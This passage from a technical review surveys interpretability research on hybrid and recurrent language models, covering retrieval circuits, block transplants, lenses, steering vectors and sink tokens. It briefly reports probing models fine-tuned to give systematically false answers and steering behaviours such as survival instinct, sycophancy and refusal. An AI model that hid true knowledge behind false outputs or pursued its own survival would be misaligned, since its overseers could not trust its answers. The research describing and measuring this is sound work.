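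A more specific test changed a dictionary entry, for example from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", and then restored block 0's original output at the changed token. The model went back to its original answer in 98% of cases. Restoring any other block's output at that token never brought the answer back. Restoring the token's input embedding worked every time, but that just gives the model the original prompt again. Later layers therefore seem to identify a token by block 0's output at that token.

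Zeng and colleagues then replaced block 0 with a linear map that treats each token separately. Retrieval stayed at 100%, although perplexity rose to 44.7. The block therefore doesn't need to move information between tokens for this task.

This leaves the circuit incomplete. The model can answer "wood" for "mango" only if some layer has linked the two, directly or through their place in the list, and a map that treats tokens separately can't do that. The paper likens the Encode block to a gather head, but the linking must happen elsewhere, perhaps in blocks 1 to 3 or in the early attention layers. Removing any one of blocks 1 to 3 lowered the reader's attention on the right entry only to between 0.53 and 0.73, so several layers may contribute to the linking.

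### From the recurrent state to the query

The Address block could affect either the reader's query or its keys. To separate the two, the researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block, then recomputed the reader's attention using the query from one run and the keys from the other. They measured selectivity, the logarithm of the attention on the right entry minus the average logarithm of the attention on the other entries.

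| Reader's query | Reader's keys | Selectivity | Right entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Address block | With Address block | 5.45 | not stated |
| Without | With | 1.36 | about half of prompts |
| With | Without | 4.80 | all prompts |

A selectivity of 5.45 means that the right entry gets about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. Computing the query without the Address block lowers this ratio to about 4, but computing the keys without it lowers the ratio only to about 120, so the block acts mainly on the query.

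The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit have a similar role, though they steer attention away from a name rather than towards an entry.

The researchers next transplanted the recurrent state. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the donor's state into the host's three Address layers, and let the host process its own last token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the states of block 0 or block 3 redirected none. Giving the Address block the donor's input at the last token while leaving the host's state in place also redirected none. So the block gets the key from its own recurrent state, not from what earlier layers wrote at the last token.

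However, the prompt ends with "The value of mango is", so the state has to hold the key for only a few tokens. The test is good evidence about how the query is built, but it does not show that the state can keep a key across a long text.

Afendulev and colleagues seem at first to contradict this result. They gave hybrid models a dictionary, erased part of the stored memory, and then asked a question about it. All nine models scored 0% when only the recurrent state was left, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 89% when only attention's stored keys and values were left.

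But the two experiments concern different information. The Address block's state holds the key named in the question. In Afendulev and colleagues' test, the question came after the wipe, so the recurrent layers could still read the key from the question and build a query, though they couldn't supply the dictionary.

The same team also combined attention's memory of one text with the recurrent state from another. Each text had its own dictionary and instruction about which language to answer in. Qwen3.5-4B always gave the value from the first text in the language specified in the second. The recurrent state therefore affects the answer even when it can't supply the value.

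A zero result in such experiments may come from a software error. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the model processes the next several tokens together. The model then behaves as if it had received no earlier text, so the state can wrongly appear to hold no information. Before recording any results, the researchers checked that the restored state changed each model's output.

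Training experiments also suggest that the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval mostly over short distances. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained hybrids of roughly 200 million parameters in which attention alternated with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or another efficient layer. Limiting the efficient layers to about 2,048 tokens of context barely changed how well the models predicted tokens that depend on distant text, while limiting attention the same way made those predictions much worse. The type of efficient layer mainly affected how quickly long-range retrieval emerged during training.

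Bick and colleagues shrank the recurrent layers' state dimension from 64 to 8 in their distilled hybrids with limited loss, so a hybrid may not need much recurrent memory.

### Exchanging blocks between Qwen and Granite

If the Address blocks of two separately trained model families do the same job, one might be able to replace the other. Zeng and colleagues first used ridge regression on pairs of activations to fit linear maps between the models' residual streams. They did not change either model's weights.

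The first cross-model test transplanted only the Address block's output. Moving it from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-1B redirected 98% of answers, and moving it in the opposite direction redirected 91%. Transplants within a single model had redirected 100% and 97%.

They then moved the block itself, so that the donor's block processed the receiver's text, with linear maps translating its input and output. Granite-7B has two Address blocks, each followed by its own reader, so they replaced both with Qwen's single block. For the reverse exchange, they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19 to stop later layers from compensating. This cutoff lowered Qwen's own accuracy to 75%.

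| Donor → receiver | Receiver's block removed | Linear map instead | Donor's block with token mixing zeroed | Donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The last exchange recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by removing the block. Granite-7B normally has an attention layer between its two Address blocks, but the researchers ran the blocks without it. They suggest that a computation spread over several blocks and an attention layer is harder to move.

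Neither family can use the other's block without a fitted linear map, so the two do not share a format. The maps don't explain the three successes, though, because a linear map applied to one token at a time can't move the key from an earlier position to the last one. The controls support this, since accuracy never exceeded 30% without the donor's token mixing.

The controls don't include a different recurrent block from the same donor. In this task, the Address block has to bring a recent key to the last token, and perhaps many recurrent blocks could do that with suitable maps around them. The exchange shows that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 blocks can fill the same role in a circuit, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by the same internal steps.

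### More Address blocks in larger models

The researchers repeated the removals and transplants on six sizes of Qwen3.5. The largest, 35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token.

| Qwen3.5 model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
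| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

(The 92% for the 9B model is its average over the three prompt formats. Accuracy stayed at 100% in two of them and fell to 76% in the third.)

In models with up to 9B parameters, the first reader passes information to the later ones, so a single transplant redirects them all. In the two largest models, the readers don't get their query from one another. Different Address blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer.

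Size may not be the only cause. Granite-7B already needs two Address blocks, and transplanting only the first changed at most 6% of its answers. A model's reliance on these blocks doesn't depend simply on size either, since removing them did no harm at 27B but a great deal at 35B-A3B. Circuit searches that test one block at a time can therefore fail in a large hybrid even when the blocks together control the answer.

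### Retrieval by position, by key or by pointer

The donor and host prompts contain the same dictionary in the same order, so a transplant can't show whether the Address block specifies "mango" or "the fourth entry".

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, used prompts that separate these possibilities, following a taxonomy that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had developed on transformers. Suppose a prompt puts its first object in box B and a hat in box C, then asks about an object in box D. In a second prompt, the hat comes first, is in box A, and is what the question is about. The researchers patch the residual stream near the end of the first prompt with activations from the second. The model's answer then depends on what those activations specify:

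- **Positional:** they specify the first entry, and the model answers B.
- **Lexical:** they specify the hat, and the model answers C.
- **Reflexive:** they point to the answer itself, and the model answers A.

An answer of D means that the patch had no effect, and any other box counts as unknown.

Most of the study concerns how transformers encode position, but an appendix covers three hybrids. Across 29 tasks with 20 entries each, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.72 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.60 in Granite-1B and 0.59 in RecurrentGemma-2B. The ratio ranged from 0.59 to 1.85 in the 13 transformers that encode position the same way in every layer, so all three hybrids were within that range, with Granite-1B and RecurrentGemma-2B at the bottom.

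These two hybrids fit the taxonomy less well than their ratios suggest, because nearly half of their answers matched none of the three mechanisms. Of the answers that the researchers could classify, less than 10% were reflexive, the lowest share in any model they tested.

The unknown answers could come from a retrieval mechanism that transformers lack, but model size is a simpler explanation. Among the transformers, Qwen3-1.7B had 43% unknown answers and SmolLM3-3B had 41%, while most of the larger models had far fewer. A near miss, such as the box next to the right one, also counts as unknown. Enouen and Galhotra leave the question open. Comparing the hybrids with transformers of the same size and accuracy would help settle it.

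### Fine-tuning can break long-range recall

Further training can also damage the lookup. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned hybrids distilled from transformers on step-by-step solutions to math problems. HypeNet-9B's score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 17.6% to 39.8%, but its accuracy at finding a fact hidden in about 256,000 tokens of text fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Fine-tuning does not always cause this loss, since ordinary instruction tuning raised the same accuracy to 78.4%.

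Their explanation is that each step of a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. Training on such text therefore does little to reinforce attention to distant tokens, and the matrices that compute queries and keys gradually come to favour nearby ones. This argument does not rely on recurrent layers, so it could apply to transformers too, but a hybrid has fewer attention layers that could compensate.

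To test the explanation, the researchers restored the attention layers' query and key matrices from before fine-tuning and kept all the other fine-tuned weights. In HypeNet-2B, accuracy on the same kind of test at 128,000 tokens had fallen from 88.0% to 48.4%. Restoring these matrices raised it to 83.2% and lowered the MATH500 score by less than one point. When the researchers restored the value matrices instead, accuracy fell further, to 36.6%.

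The same repair raised HypeNet-9B's score on the longer test only from 9.4% to 19.6%, so something else must have changed too. The Address block suggests that the recurrent layers may be involved. They help build the vector from which an attention layer computes its query, and fine-tuning changed them as well. Zhou and colleagues restored weights only in the attention layers. Restoring the recurrent layers just before them would show whether fine-tuning had also made the queries worse.

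## Lenses and steering vectors on the residual stream and the recurrent state

Many interpretability methods work without identifying a circuit. A lens uses an intermediate activation to rank the words in the vocabulary, a steering vector pushes the model towards some behaviour, and a probe predicts a label from an activation. All three usually work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers, so they should carry over more easily than circuits do. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested this in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* and also tried steering the recurrent state.

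### The tuned lens

The simplest lens is the logit lens. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output step directly to the residual vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) .$$

The logit lens applies $W_U$, the matrix that gives every vocabulary word a score, to the output of a middle layer. Zeng and colleagues did something similar when they cut hybrid models off after each layer to see where the answer first appeared. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer does. That assumption is weakest in early layers. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens fails entirely on some transformers, such as BLOOM and OPT.

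The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, so the logits become $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. As in transformers, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

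Mamba's lenses had higher perplexity than those of Pythia and RWKV at the same relative depth. This is probably because the Mamba models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into token scores, a design choice unrelated to recurrence. In the earliest layers, the residual vector is still close to the input token's vector, so the lens returns that token instead of a prediction of the next one.

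### Steering with activations and with the state

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues developed on transformers, computes a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in slang. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting the change) and the other with the opposite letter. The steering vector for a layer is the difference between the average activations at that letter:

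$$v_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}) .$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the residual stream should then make the behaviour more or less likely on new questions, depending on the sign of the multiplier.

Paulo and colleagues tested steering for seven behaviours on Mamba-2.8B and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5, after fine-tuning both for chat. Steering worked best in the middle layers, but the effects were modest. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly responded. RWKV-5 also responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, though more consistently. All these figures come from the layer that worked best at each multiplier,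 so they are closer to upper limits than to what a user would get by fixing the layer in advance.

State steering applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state. It changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-5, but combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly, and the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination did slightly worse than one method alone. Some overlap is expected because later layers compute their states from the residual stream, so ordinary steering changes those states too.

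State steering has a practical advantage over ordinary steering, which adds its vector at every token the model generates. One addition to the state can last because the state carries the change forward. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV-5's states for "Use French." and "Write in English.", and added half of it once, just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. A vector for text-message style produced a chatty message at strength 1 and only "U ok?" at strength 2. These are selected examples, reported without success rates.

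Sunku Mohan and colleagues steer Mamba by amplifying existing activations. In the layer they identified as a bottleneck in Mamba-130M, they multiply 435 activation subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2, factors they chose using text from the Pile. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for any task. However, the evidence is inconsistent. They say Mamba gains most on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where they report a gain of 17.5%. But in their comparison of layers, steering the bottleneck layer gives an IFEval score of 72.5%, unchanged from the unsteered model, and steering any other layer lowers it.

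### Probes on models that give wrong answers

The third method Paulo and colleagues tested concerns models whose output is false although their activations may still contain the truth. They fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM on eleven true-or-false tasks so that each model answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy Alice prompts and tested them on hard Bob prompts. (They did not run this experiment on RWKV.)

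The metric is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across tasks, a probe that uses the difference between the mean "true" and "false" activations averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, and logistic regression averaged 0.76 and 0.69. Scores varied widely by task, and on Mamba the difference probe scored 0.98 on one task and about 0.5 on two others.

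A linear probe can recover correct answers from a recurrent model about as well as from a comparable transformer. But a successful probe shows only that the information is in the activations, and in Mamba-2 such information can have little causal effect.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns to match a model's final output, which is a drawback for studying how the model reaches an answer. For example, one of Wang and Reid's prompts, discussed below, asks what lies across the northern border of the state that is home to the Space Needle. A researcher may want to know whether the model went through "Seattle" to reach the answer, "Canada", but a tuned lens tends to skip ahead to "Canada".

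Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to bring out such intermediate concepts. It involves three steps:

1. **Measure.** Take the residual vector at one layer and position, and compute how a small change to it would change the final layer's residual vectors at that position and all later ones. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian.
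2. **Average.** Average the Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer.
3. **Read.** Multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and apply the output step, which gives $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$.

The result is a list of words that the activation would make the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens is not trained towards the right output.

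Because the lens averages over contexts, it can miss a direction that has strong but inconsistent effects. Suppose one direction in the residual stream raises the score of "Seattle" by 2 in every context, while another raises it by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens keeps the first direction and loses the second, even though the second has larger effects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens generally favours directions whose effects are large and similar across contexts and token positions. They also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it. Barez and colleagues note that the lens also works best in a limited range of layers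 and describes activations only in single tokens.

The lens gives each vocabulary word its own direction, which researchers can use to edit activations as well as read them. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, then swapped that item's direction with another's. The new item entered the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They argue that these directions form a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small set of contents that many processes can use.

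### Extending the lens to the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens to the recurrent states of Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. Write $s_t$ for a layer's state at token $t$, flattened into one long vector. It can affect the rest of the computation in only two ways: $C_t$ reads it into the layer's current output $y_t$, and $A_{t+1}$ carries what is kept of it into the next state $s_{t+1}$. Let $Z$ be the sum of the final layer's residual vectors over the prompt. The effect on $Z$ through the current output alone is

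$$r_t = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\, C_t .$$

The full effect $g_t$ adds whatever the next state passes on:

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1}A_{t+1} ,$$

with $g_t = r_t$ at the last token. One computes it backwards from the end of the prompt. Take a state with one number, a constant $A$ of 0.5, and values of $r$ of 2, 0 and 4 at three tokens. Then $g_3 = 4$, $g_2 = 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and $g_1 = 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. At the second token the state has no effect through the current output, yet it still matters because the third token reads what is left of it.

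Averaging $g_t$ over positions and prompts gives the full-path lens, and averaging $r_t$ gives a readout-only lens. The readout-only lens leaves out effects that pass through later states of the same layer but still includes effects on later tokens that pass through higher layers. The recurrence itself adds no approximation, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the layer's input, which the layer's own state cannot change.

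The state lens and the ordinary residual lens both map into the final layer's coordinates, so Wang and Reid could scale the two results to the same length and add them. They call this a joint readout.

### How much the state adds to the reading

To compare lenses, Wang and Reid used six families of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as "Seattle" in the example above. For each concept they took its best rank in any layer and converted it to a score between 0 and 1 on a logarithmic scale. A concept that ranks first somewhere scores 1, a best rank of 10 scores about 0.5, and one that never reaches the top 100 scores 0. The results for Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, were:

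| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian, residual | Jacobian, state | Joint | State scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | **0.679** | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | **0.647** | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | **0.807** | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | **0.114** | 0.049 |
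| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | **0.237** | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | **0.714** | 0.040 |

The last column is a control in which Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the state lens, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement. Scores fell almost to zero on most tasks, so the lens depends on how the state encodes a concept. The evidence is weakest for poetry, where the scores for the real and shuffled states differ by only 0.052.

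The state does have an advantage over the residual stream, but the gap between the two Jacobian lenses overstates it on some tasks. On order of operations, the Jacobian lens scored 0.795 on the state and 0.460 on the residual stream, but the tuned lens scored 0.666 on the same residual stream. The residual Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on three of the six tasks, whereas on Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, it beat both the logit and tuned lenses on all six.

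One possible reason is that Mamba-2's Jacobians vary widely with context. The average cosine similarity between Jacobians at two random positions was 0.03 in the first layer, 0.16 halfway up and 0.54 near the top, so averaging them in the lower layers discards much of what each one contains. Wang and Reid do not claim that this explains the scores.

A second control makes the gain from the joint readout harder to interpret. Adding a scrambled state to the residual readout raised four of the six scores above those of the residual readout alone. On poetry, the scrambled combination reached 0.092, most of the way to the real combination's 0.114. Perhaps noise gives a word more chances to rank well in one of the 63 layers. But on multihop questions, the scrambled combination scored only 0.431, well below the real one's 0.679, so there the state contributes information that the residual lens misses.

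The pattern holds beyond Mamba-2. Adding the state without rescaling it outperformed the residual Jacobian lens on all six tasks for the original Mamba and on five of the six for each of two versions of Mamba-3.

It is less clear that the state and the residual stream use the same format, as a shared workspace would suggest. Wang and Reid isolated the 16 output directions that the two lenses share most closely. Keeping only those directions cut Mamba-2's joint multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them lowered it only to 0.643. Most of the readable content therefore lies outside these 16 directions, although the remaining directions may also contain shared content.

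### Keeping a concept readable

The Space Needle prompt suggests that the state might retain information while it is absent from the residual stream. The prompt never mentions "Seattle", but in Mamba-2 both lenses detect it by the end of "Needle". It then stays in first place in the layer 28 state until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", and returns to first place only at the last token.

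Mamba-2 showed the opposite pattern on a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt and never reached the state's top 100, yet the model answered correctly. Wang and Reid chose both examples for illustration, and they treat the second as evidence against any general rule that the state stores a concept until it is needed in the residual stream.

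In a less selective test, they gave models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average count for the state was 7.5 in the original Mamba, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in the hybrid Nemotron 3.5. For the residual stream, it was 2.1 in Pythia and 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B.

These numbers do not show that recurrent models remember more than transformers, because Wang and Reid did not apply a lens to Pythia's stored keys and values. Attention can retrieve old words from these, so Pythia does not need to carry them in its residual stream. In the residual stream alone, the three Mamba models average between 0.5 and 1.0 words, fewer than Pythia.

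Qwen3.6-27B is also a poor example of a transformer because it is a hybrid. According to Qwen's model card, 48 of its 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, whose recurrent states Wang and Reid did not read. They took the model's numbers from their earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which uses it as the standard transformer baseline.

The counts also depend on how many layers the lens covers. For the original Mamba, the count rose from 0.3 to 7.5 words when the lens covered all 63 layers instead of a sparse subset. These counts measure what this lens can detect, which may be much less than the state contains.

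### Making the model name a concept

If the lens directions matter to the model, changing them should change its output. In the naming task, the prompt gives examples such as a fruit and an instrument, then asks for a country. Suppose the model would answer "Canada" and the researchers want "Brazil". Let $a$ and $b$ be the lens directions for the two words, each of length one, and $x$ the activation. Wang and Reid compared three edits:

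- **Plain transfer** removes the activation's component along $a$ and adds the same amount along $b$: $x + (x \cdot a)(b - a)$.
- **Sign-guarded steering** uses the size of that component and ignores its sign: $x + |x \cdot a|(b - a)$.
- **Exchange** swaps the activation's coordinates along $a$ and $b$ and leaves everything else as it was.

The sign matters because an activation can have a negative component along the direction of the word the model is about to output. Suppose the model is about to output "Canada", the directions for "Canada" and "Brazil" are perpendicular, and the activation's coordinates along them are −2 and 1. Exchange changes these to 1 and −2, and plain transfer changes them to 0 and −1, so both lower the "Brazil" coordinate. Sign-guarded steering raises it, giving −4 and 3.

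The researchers edited every prompt position in the middle half of the layers and counted a success when the target entered the model's top five predictions for the next token. All targets had started outside the top ten.

| Model | Exchange, both places | Plain transfer, both | Sign-guarded, both | Plain transfer, state only | Sign-guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 19% | 100% | 96% | 7% | 65% |
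| Mamba-2 | 34% | 14% | 99% | 0% | 77% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 97% | 93% | 16% | 91% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 94% | 100% | 1% | 79% |
| Pythia (residual stream only) | 61% | 100% | 75% | | |

("Both places" means the residual stream and the recurrent state together.)

Wang and Reid emphasise that their new guarded transfer improves on exchange, from 114 to 333 successes in 335 trials on Mamba-2. It is not better than plain transfer overall. It does much better on Mamba-2 and slightly better on Nemotron, but worse on the other three models, and much worse on Pythia. Its clear benefit is in the recurrent state, where it succeeds in most trials on every model and plain transfer almost always fails. At any given activation the two edits have the same size and differ only in sign, which suggests that negative components are common in the state.

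Edits of the same size in random directions never succeeded in the states of Mamba or Mamba-2, and reversing the guarded edit on Mamba-2 gave no successes either. Success therefore depends on the edit's direction, but the high success rates also depend on its size. With state edits on Mamba-2 held to a small fixed size, the target's rank improved in 332 of 335 trials, but the target entered the top five in only 49.

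In a related test, researchers inject a concept into a model's activations, ask the model to name it, and start its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". After a strong injection into the recurrent state, the concept was the top next token in 93 of 99 trials on Nemotron, 49 of 101 on Mamba-3, 4 of 99 on Mamba-2 and none on the original Mamba. Whether a model can name the concept also depends on the prompt.

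### Making the model reason with it

Models can name a concept more easily than they can reason with it. In the two-hop test, a prompt describes a country without naming it and asks which language people speak there. If the edit replaces "Brazil" with "Mexico", a model that reasons with the new concept should answer "Spanish". The table shows the answer counts over 90 trials.

| Model | Right before editing | Requested answer after exchange | Requested answer after guarded edit, both places | Edited concept itself after guarded edit, both places | Requested answer after guarded edit, state only |
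|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 20 | 6 | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 37 | 2 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 74 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 15 | 1 | 73 | 5 |
| Pythia (residual stream only) | 19 | 5 | 2 | 72 | |

Exchange produced the requested answer in 5 to 15 trials per model. On every model except Nemotron, one or two of those trials would have counted as successes without any edit. When exchange failed, the model usually gave the same first token as before. When sign-guarded steering failed, the model often said the new concept instead of using it. For example, when asked for Einstein's first name with "Einstein" replaced by "Newton", all four recurrent and hybrid models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

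This kind of failure may follow from how the lens is defined. The lens finds directions that raise the probability of producing a word, so pushing strongly along the "Newton" direction should make the model more likely to say "Newton". This is an inference, and Wang and Reid stress that their data do not identify the cause. The test is also limited because most of the models got fewer than a third of the original questions right.

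Mamba-3 is the exception, because steering only its state gave the requested answer in 16 trials, 15 of them new, while steering both the state and the residual stream gave it in none. In one prompt about an animal's nose, the edit replaced "elephant" with "snake". The state-only edit produced the requested "tongue", but the joint edit produced "snake". The joint edit likewise produced the substituted concept itself in 11 of the 16 trials where the state-only edit had succeeded. This interference is specific to the guarded edit, since plain transfer on Mamba-3 gave 12 requested answers when applied to the state alone and 14 when applied to both.

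Redirection worked best in the residual stream of the hybrid, Nemotron, where plain transfer gave the requested answer in 31 of 90 trials. The same edit to Nemotron's state never gave the requested answer. Testing only exchange would therefore underestimate what lens directions can do. The state's role would also be overestimated if Mamba-3 were the only model tested.

The three abilities differ most clearly in Mamba-2. Its state outperforms the residual stream on all six reading tasks, and steering the state alone makes the model name the target in 77% of trials, but the same kind of edit redirects almost no two-hop answers. Wang and Reid also removed up to ten of the most active lens directions from the state at every position in the middle layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. Apparently, Mamba-2 either does not need those readable directions for these questions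 or has the same information elsewhere.

Mamba-2's recurrent state may still contribute to answers, mostly through directions that this lens discards. A lens edit changes only a few directions, chosen for their average effect on words, whereas transplanting whole states redirected nearly all dictionary lookups in Qwen3.5-9B.

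## Boundary tokens in Mamba and the limits of locating a circuit

The gap between what can be read in Mamba-2 and what affects its output also appears with boundary tokens, which are newlines and the beginning-of-text token (BOS). In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) labelled Mamba-2 heads by how strongly they respond to these tokens, then tested whether the labelled heads are the ones that affect the output. The idea for the experiment came from transformers, which also treat the first token unusually.

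### Attention sinks in transformers

Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called this an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and showed that transformers rely on it. When Llama-2-13B kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their content.

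Their explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head reads 100 tokens and scores them all 0. Each token gets 1% of the weight, and the head outputs the average of 100 unrelated values. If the first token scores 10 instead, it gets 99.6%. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's value vector in Llama 3 is much smaller than average, so a head that attends to it outputs almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the weight left for the other tokens as an implicit gate on the head's output.

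Training experiments support this account. Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In billion-parameter models, it was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with a sigmoid that scores each token independently. In smaller models, they found that sinks returned when the sigmoid weights had to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax makes sinks unavoidable in one simple task, where a model must average the earlier tokens when it sees a trigger and otherwise output zero. ReLU attention can solve the same task without a sink.

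### Sinks without a softmax

Mamba has no softmax and already has an explicit gate, so it has no obvious need for a sink. Whether it has one depends on the measurement. Endy and colleagues found that cutting the last token's connection to the first matters in transformers but hardly at all in Mamba. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that weight in Falcon-Mamba-7B's implicit attention matrices concentrates on the first token in later layers.

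Both results can be right, because a large weight on a small input adds little to the output. In a transformer, the cut also shifts the first token's weight to the other tokens, so it changes the output even if the first token contributed nothing.

Jiang and Zhang measured a third quantity, the timestep, which controls how much a Mamba layer forgets and writes. They use "state sink" to mean the unusually large timesteps that many units have at boundary tokens. A large timestep at a newline could clear out the previous line. At BOS there is nothing to clear, so a large timestep would only store the token strongly. No constraint like softmax forces these timesteps to be large, because a token's timestep does not compete with those of other tokens.

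### Labelling units and testing them

The units were channels in the original Mamba and heads in Mamba-2, where all the channels of a head share one timestep. For each unit, Jiang and Zhang averaged the timestep's raw value (before the function that makes it positive) over four classes of token: BOS, newlines, punctuation and ordinary words that follow a space. From each average, they subtracted the unit's average on other tokens. They called a unit a specialist if this difference exceeded 0.5 for exactly one class, and a dual unit if it did so for two. BOS specialists made up 29.4% of channels in the largest Mamba and 5.0% of heads in the largest Mamba-2, where another 35.4% of heads were dual.

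Before running the main experiment, they predicted that at least three of four other measures of a sink, including unusually large activations and how long information survives in the state, would pick out much the same units. They expected an overlap above 0.4, where overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number that appear in at least one set. The observed overlaps were at most about 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Which units belong to the state sink therefore depends heavily on how it is measured.

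The main experiment was a pre-registered grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, units, layers, task and random seed. The researchers evaluated 6,048 of them because they postponed two of the four tasks. The other two tasks measured loss on the first eight tokens after BOS and loss where the next token is a newline. Loss is measured in nats, and each extra nat divides the correct token's probability by about 2.7. As a control, they ablated equally many randomly chosen units without the label and subtracted the resulting rise in loss.

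In the original Mamba with 130 million parameters, zeroing the BOS specialists raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than zeroing random channels did, which makes the right token about 43 times less likely than in the control. The difference was 2.13 nats at 2.8 billion parameters. In four Pythia transformers, zeroing the heads that the researchers had labelled by their attention to BOS raised the loss by 0.59 to 2.22 nats more than zeroing random heads did.

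### A second set of heads in Mamba-2

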